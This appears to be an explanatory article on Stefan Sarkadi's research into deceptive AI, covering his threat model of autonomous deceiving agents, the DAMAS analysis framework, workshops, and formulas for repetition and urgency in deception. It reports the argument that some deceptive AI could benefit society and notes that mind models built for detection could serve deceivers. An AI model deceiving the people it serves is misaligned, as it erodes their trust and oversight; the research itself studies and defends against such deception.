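Sarkadi does not want to ban deceptive AI. According to the doctoral project that Safe and Trusted AI built around the 2023 article, the ethics of a deception depend on its aims and context, and some deceptive AI could benefit society. Designers would have to keep examining what their systems do in use rather than rely on ethical rules set in advance.

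Sarkadi worries most about the first kind of system. In the 2024 paper, he describes a threat from fully autonomous agents that form their own reasons and methods for deceiving and can outwit both people and other machines. He excludes scripted chatbots and "stochastic parrots", a dismissive term for language models that produce sentences without understanding them.

Sarkadi fears that autonomous deceivers would pollute the information that people and machines share until nobody could rely on it. He also thinks researchers have neglected the problem. By his count, 1,480 AI publications between 2000 and 2022 mentioned deception in their title or abstract, compared with 10,493 that mentioned trust.

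His most detailed proposed remedy is DAMAS, a software framework for analysing deception. DAMAS would simulate what each party knows, what it believes about the others, and how the organisations and surroundings influence its choices. Researchers would supply the models, and analysts could change the assumptions and see whether the deception still happened. He rejects lie detectors that look for signs such as brief facial expressions, because research on people has found that these methods do only slightly better than chance.

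Suppose a company's engineers report that a new product is on schedule, but it misses its launch date. The engineers may have lied to their managers, or the managers may have misled investors with reports that were true when written. DAMAS would lay out both stories step by step and, using a method by the argumentation researcher Floris Bex, link each step to the evidence for or against it. The analyst would then choose the story with the best support. Analysts already compare competing hypotheses by hand, but Sarkadi notes that they find this tedious and mentally demanding.

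He also calls for deceptive AI to be accountable and transparent, in line with ethical guidelines from the European Union's expert group on AI and the engineering body IEEE. These requirements are harder to reconcile with deception than the analytical tools are. An agent that announces its deceptions will rarely succeed, so it would have to be transparent to a regulator or an owner rather than to its target.

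DAMAS was still a proposal in 2024. Sarkadi suggests that it could ensure "bias-free intelligence analysis", which is too optimistic, since he acknowledges in the same paper that a framework built on a biased theory of deception will produce errors. The method also carries a risk, because the software needs a good model of the target's mind to predict how a deceiver will exploit the target, and a deceiver could use the same model.

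## Workshops, edited volumes and the move to Lincoln, 2020 to 2026

### The argumentation handbook

Sarkadi's plan for DAMAS draws on argumentation, a branch of AI that treats reasoning as a contest between arguments. He had worked in the field since his doctorate, when he and several fellow students at King's founded the Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI.

The first volume of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020) contains 11 short papers from doctoral research. Sarkadi was one of its five editors, who wanted to give students a citable, peer-reviewed publication and encourage collaboration in the field. The editors reviewed the papers themselves and four of them contributed papers, so the volume was more of a showcase than a selective journal. The handbook has been part of COMMA, a conference on computational argumentation, since 2022,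 and HIDE Lab notes that students who submit to it can usually present their work at COMMA's summer school.

Timotheus Kampik's chapter has a simple example of how the field works. The argument "it is raining" attacks the argument for leaving the house without an umbrella. Nothing attacks the first argument, so it is accepted and the second is rejected. Circles are harder, as when a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. Under one common rule, an acceptable set of arguments must contain no internal attacks and must attack every argument that attacks it. No argument in the circle attacks its attacker, so the rule accepts none of them.

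Federico Castagna's chapter is closer to Sarkadi's interests. In it, a prosecutor asks a fictional Mr Corleone about 20 million dollars in his bank account. Corleone says he inherited it from his aunt Mary, who died a month ago. The prosecutor accepts this for the sake of argument, then produces records showing that Mary Corleone died three years ago. Corleone replies that he meant a different relative, Mary Rossi. The prosecutor accepts that too, again for the sake of argument, and finds no record that she ever existed.

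The prosecutor never has to believe Corleone or assume the opposite of what he says. In Sarkadi's 2019 model, the sceptical Ivan had only those two options, so a truthful answer could mislead him. Sarkadi's own chapter was about modelling deception with similar dialogue games.

### The workshops on deceptive AI

Sarkadi also co-organised and chaired the first two International Workshops on Deceptive AI, which ran alongside the European Conference on AI (ECAI) in 2020 and IJCAI in 2021. The lab's reading list includes two earlier meetings on the subject: a 2015 symposium on deceptive and counter-deceptive machines and a 2017 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

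Springer published the joint proceedings of the two workshops as *Deceptive AI*, which Sarkadi edited with Benjamin Wright, Peta Masters and Peter McBurney. Masters's doctoral thesis, at RMIT in Melbourne, was about goal recognition and deception in path-planning. An observer can often guess where a robot is going from how it moves. To hide its destination, a robot can take a route that would suit several possible destinations. Masters then worked on deceptive AI at the University of Melbourne in a team under Wally Smith, a psychologist and amateur magician.

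### Theory of mind at AAAI

Sarkadi's next workshop series, ToM4AI, covers the broader subject of theory of mind. He organises it with Nitay Alon, his co-author on the ℵ-IPOMDP paper; Joseph Barnby, who works across AI and psychiatry; and Reuth Mirsky, a computer scientist at Tufts University. The workshops take place at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

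The first workshop, in 2025, attracted over 50 submissions and more than 150 attendees, according to the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). The keynote speakers listed by ToM4AI included the MIT cognitive scientists Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum. The second workshop, in Singapore on 26 January 2026, attracted over 60 submissions and more than 100 attendees, according to Alon, Barnby and colleagues in *ToM4AI 2026*, the volume of papers that the four organisers edited. Sarkadi co-wrote two papers in it, one of them with Alison Panisson, a colleague from the Brazilian side of his doctoral work. The organisers announced a special issue on the subject in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*.

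Much of the discussion in Singapore was about what current AI lacks and how to test for it. According to *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2026 AAAI Conference*, by Abbasi-Asl, Ali and colleagues, Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University argued that language models largely fail to draw the inferences about individuals, relationships and cultures that people make all the time. Geoff Bird, a psychologist at Oxford, urged computer scientists to give up flawed tests. He thinks mental states lie along continuums and some are harder to represent than others, and a test with one right answer about one belief captures little of that.

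The organisers ran a hackathon, the "ToM-a-Thon", to find problems that require theory of mind and go beyond the Sally-Anne test, a standard test for young children. In the test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble. To answer "in the basket", the child must distinguish Sally's false belief from the truth.

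*All You Need is Sally-Anne* (2025) parodies the conclusions that engineers draw when language models pass theory-of-mind tests. A model that gives the right answer may have seen the test's story, or one very like it, many times in its training text. The abstract describes a model that surpasses tests designed for three-year-olds and presents this as strong support for theory of mind in AI. The conclusion identifies the paper as an April Fool's submission and criticises the tests in earnest, so the abstract is not evidence that AI has theory of mind.

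### Should AI read minds as people do?

Sarkadi is the first-named author of the Editors' Note that opens the 2026 volume. The note grew out of questions the organisers had raised in their closing remarks, which ToM4AI (2026) published as a summary of the day. One question was whether AI could have the benefits of theory of mind without becoming more like a human.

The four editors start from the conditions in which people read one another's minds. People have reputations to protect, fear exclusion from the group, can be hurt, want company, and know that they will die. These pressures shape how people interpret each other, and a machine feels none of them. The editors are not sure that it even makes sense to imagine a machine that lacks these pressures but can still adapt to others and catch what they leave unsaid, though they find the idea tempting. Human theory of mind, they write, arose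 from those pressures as well as from the need to process information.

How an ability arose doesn't determine what it needs to work, though, and another paper in *ToM4AI 2026* gives some reason to think the benefits can be separated. Saeed Hedayatian, Varun Bhatt and colleagues wanted to train a generalist agent that could cooperate with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, a game in which players share a kitchen. They trained it with an unusually varied population of partners, but the variety made it worse at working with strangers. It helped more to train with partners whose behaviour the agent could learn to model from their actions, which the researchers treat as one aspect of theory of mind. The agents had neither a reputation nor a fear of death. But anticipating a partner in a cooking game is very different from noticing that a friend's "I'm fine" means the opposite, and the editors'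 doubt is mostly about cases like the second.

The Note then discusses biases, which cognitive scientists study to learn how the mind works and engineers treat as errors to remove. The editors think engineers should take more notice of how biases help people, such as by building trust and saving the effort of calculating what someone else will believe and do. For example, people assume that others believe what they say. This assumption is often wrong, but checking every statement would make conversation impossible.

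Having defended human bias, the editors nevertheless suggest in their conclusion that human-like social intelligence may be the wrong goal for engineers. In their view, AI is a strange technology that doesn't need to copy human relationships, and if it doesn't, it may avoid some of the harms to which people are vulnerable. People might also be less inclined to treat it as human, although the editors concede that it is hard not to when machines produce human language.

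The two halves of the Note are consistent if a machine can understand a bias without having it, though the editors don't draw this distinction explicitly. A machine that deals with people needs to know that they trust too readily or panic under pressure, but it doesn't have to do so itself. But reputation and the fear of exclusion help keep people honest, and a machine that understood human weaknesses and had nothing to lose would be well equipped to deceive. Any restraint would have to come from its design or from outside, as with the policing in Sarkadi's 2021 simulations.

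### The Centre for Defence and Security AI

The Editors' Note gives Sarkadi's affiliation as the Centre for Defence and Security AI (CDSAI) at the University of Lincoln. The centre began as a partnership with QinetiQ, a British defence technology company. In September 2023 the university and QinetiQ signed an agreement to develop a national centre for AI in defence and security. They wanted it to carry out research and training and to address the ethics of military AI and "assurance", which means establishing that a system is safe to rely on.

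The university established the centre in April 2024 and appointed Fiona Strens as its founding director (University of Lincoln, *Centre for Defence and Security Artificial Intelligence Launches*, 2024). Strens had begun her career at the Ministry of Defence and later co-founded CrowdVision, a company that tracks how crowds move through airports and venues. The centre coordinates defence and security research across the university. Its remit includes decisions in military operations and crises, and the security of food and energy supplies. Lincolnshire has several important Royal Air Force bases, and the university already had a well-regarded institute for agricultural technology.

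A year later, the centre was recruiting an associate professor to build up a research portfolio in support of "complex, high-stakes decision-making" (University of Lincoln, *Associate Professor in AI for Defence & Security*, April 2025). The main duties were to win grants, publish, supervise researchers and work with military and industrial partners. There would be no teaching for an agreed period, and the university would pay for a doctoral student straight away. The associate professor would also lead a group of social scientists, psychologists, criminologists and engineers with an interest in high-stakes decisions. Candidates had to be willing to undergo national security vetting.

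Sarkadi fits the description in the advertisement well and now holds the advertised title. The advertisement also lists Simon Parsons, his co-author since his doctoral years, as the centre's AI lead. This doesn't prove that Sarkadi got the job by answering the advertisement.

Sarkadi probably moved to Lincoln between autumn 2025 and March 2026. *AAAI Workshop on Theory of Mind (ToM4AI)* (Mirsky, 2025), a call for papers from September that was still circulating in October, listed him at King's. The 2026 volume, dated 18 March, lists him at Lincoln. He could have started earlier, since academics are often slow to update their affiliations.

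### The team

Sarkadi's research group, HIDE Lab, now spans three universities. It lists two postdoctoral researchers at the Lincoln centre, neither of them an obvious specialist in deception. Tarun Gangil's background is in computer vision and medical imaging, and Callum Berger wrote a doctorate on virtual-reality horror that adapts to its audience. The lab's two doctoral students are still at King's and Imperial College London, where Sarkadi co-supervises them. Adithya Venkatadri Hulagadri studies how deception and theory of mind can emerge among agents that develop their own ways of communicating. Andrei Balcau builds digital twins, which are detailed computer models of particular real systems.

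Masters is the lab's co-investigator and, like Sarkadi, holds a UK IC fellowship. The lab lists about 18 outside collaborators. Most are universities, but one is Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science and technology laboratory.

### Inside Deception

*Inside Deception*, a short paper in *ToM4AI 2026* by Masters, Sarkadi, Tom Wallis and McBurney, is an example of the group's current work. In Sarkadi's doctoral model, Ivan could start from a false belief but reasoned correctly from it. The new paper is about people who don't reason carefully, because someone has rushed them or repeated a claim until it feels true.

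Masters and colleagues brought together researchers in fields including cybersecurity, deepfake detection, marketing and psychology, and gave them a list of 21 factors that help to deceive people. Five of these mainly conceal the truth, six create false beliefs, and ten trigger hasty action. The participants chose two to express mathematically: repetition through several channels, and the pressure of urgency or scarcity. The eventual aim is a digital twin of a fallible human observer. It would both have human biases and understand them, so that it could make the mistakes a person would make, explain how it reached them, and warn that someone may be deceiving it.

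In psychological experiments, repeating a claim makes people more inclined to believe it, even when it is plainly false. The second exposure has the biggest effect, and later repetitions add less and less. The paper's historical example is Operation Fortitude, in which the Allies misled German commanders about where they would land in France in 1944. They used dummy landing craft, fake radio traffic, and false reports from double agents, so that each source seemed to confirm the others.

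The workshop participants therefore proposed that repeats from one source should add to belief logarithmically, each counting for less than the last, while confirmation from each new source should add a full step. This is a sensible reading of the evidence, but their formula for the combined impact is less convincing because it makes each additional message count for more, whereas the experiments found that it counts for less. The formula multiplies the variance of the sending times by the square of the number of messages and by the number of channels, then divides by the time between the first and last messages. Three messages sent an hour apart through one channel score 3, and six at the same spacing score 21.

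The formula for time pressure is simpler, and Masters and colleagues took it from earlier research, which had compared three models using data from 197 participants:

TP = J((Tr − Ta)/Tr)

Tr is the time a task requires, Ta is the time available, and J converts the result to a scale such as 0 to 10. Suppose a car buyer needs 60 minutes to read the service record and ring a mechanic, but the seller says another buyer is coming in 15 minutes. The shortfall is 45 minutes out of 60, or 0.75, and if J multiplies by 10, the pressure is 7.5. With 45 minutes available, the pressure would be 2.5.

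Dividing by the time required makes sense, because being 45 minutes short matters much less in a ten-hour task, where the pressure would be 0.75 out of 10. The paper presents the formula as a combination of two simpler models, one using the ratio of the two times and the other their difference. But (Tr − Ta)/Tr equals 1 − Ta/Tr, so the result depends only on the ratio. Any advantage over the ratio model must come from how J converts the numbers into people's judgements.

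More importantly, Masters and colleagues stress that pressure depends on how much time people think they have. If the other buyer doesn't exist, the car buyer may have all week but still feel a pressure of 7.5, and the formula would give the same value for an honest deadline. To detect deception, the software would also need evidence that the deadline is false. Masters and colleagues suggest looking for contradictions, such as empty shelves when the product is known to be available.

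Masters and colleagues also use the formula for scarcity, replacing time with quantity. Someone who needs four tyres when the shop has one is missing three of the four, which again gives 0.75. They call the two concepts precisely equivalent, but the formula fails on "only one left", a sales line they quote. A buyer who needs one car and sees one for sale has no shortfall, so the formula gives a pressure of zero. This buyer worries that someone else will take the car, and the formula has no term for competition.

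Masters and colleagues report no tests of the formulas on people facing real deceivers. For future work, they suggest using wearable devices to measure signs of stress such as heart rate and blood pressure, which might predict poor decisions more reliably. The buyer's fear of losing the last car would raise their pulse, but excitement about buying it would have much the same effect.
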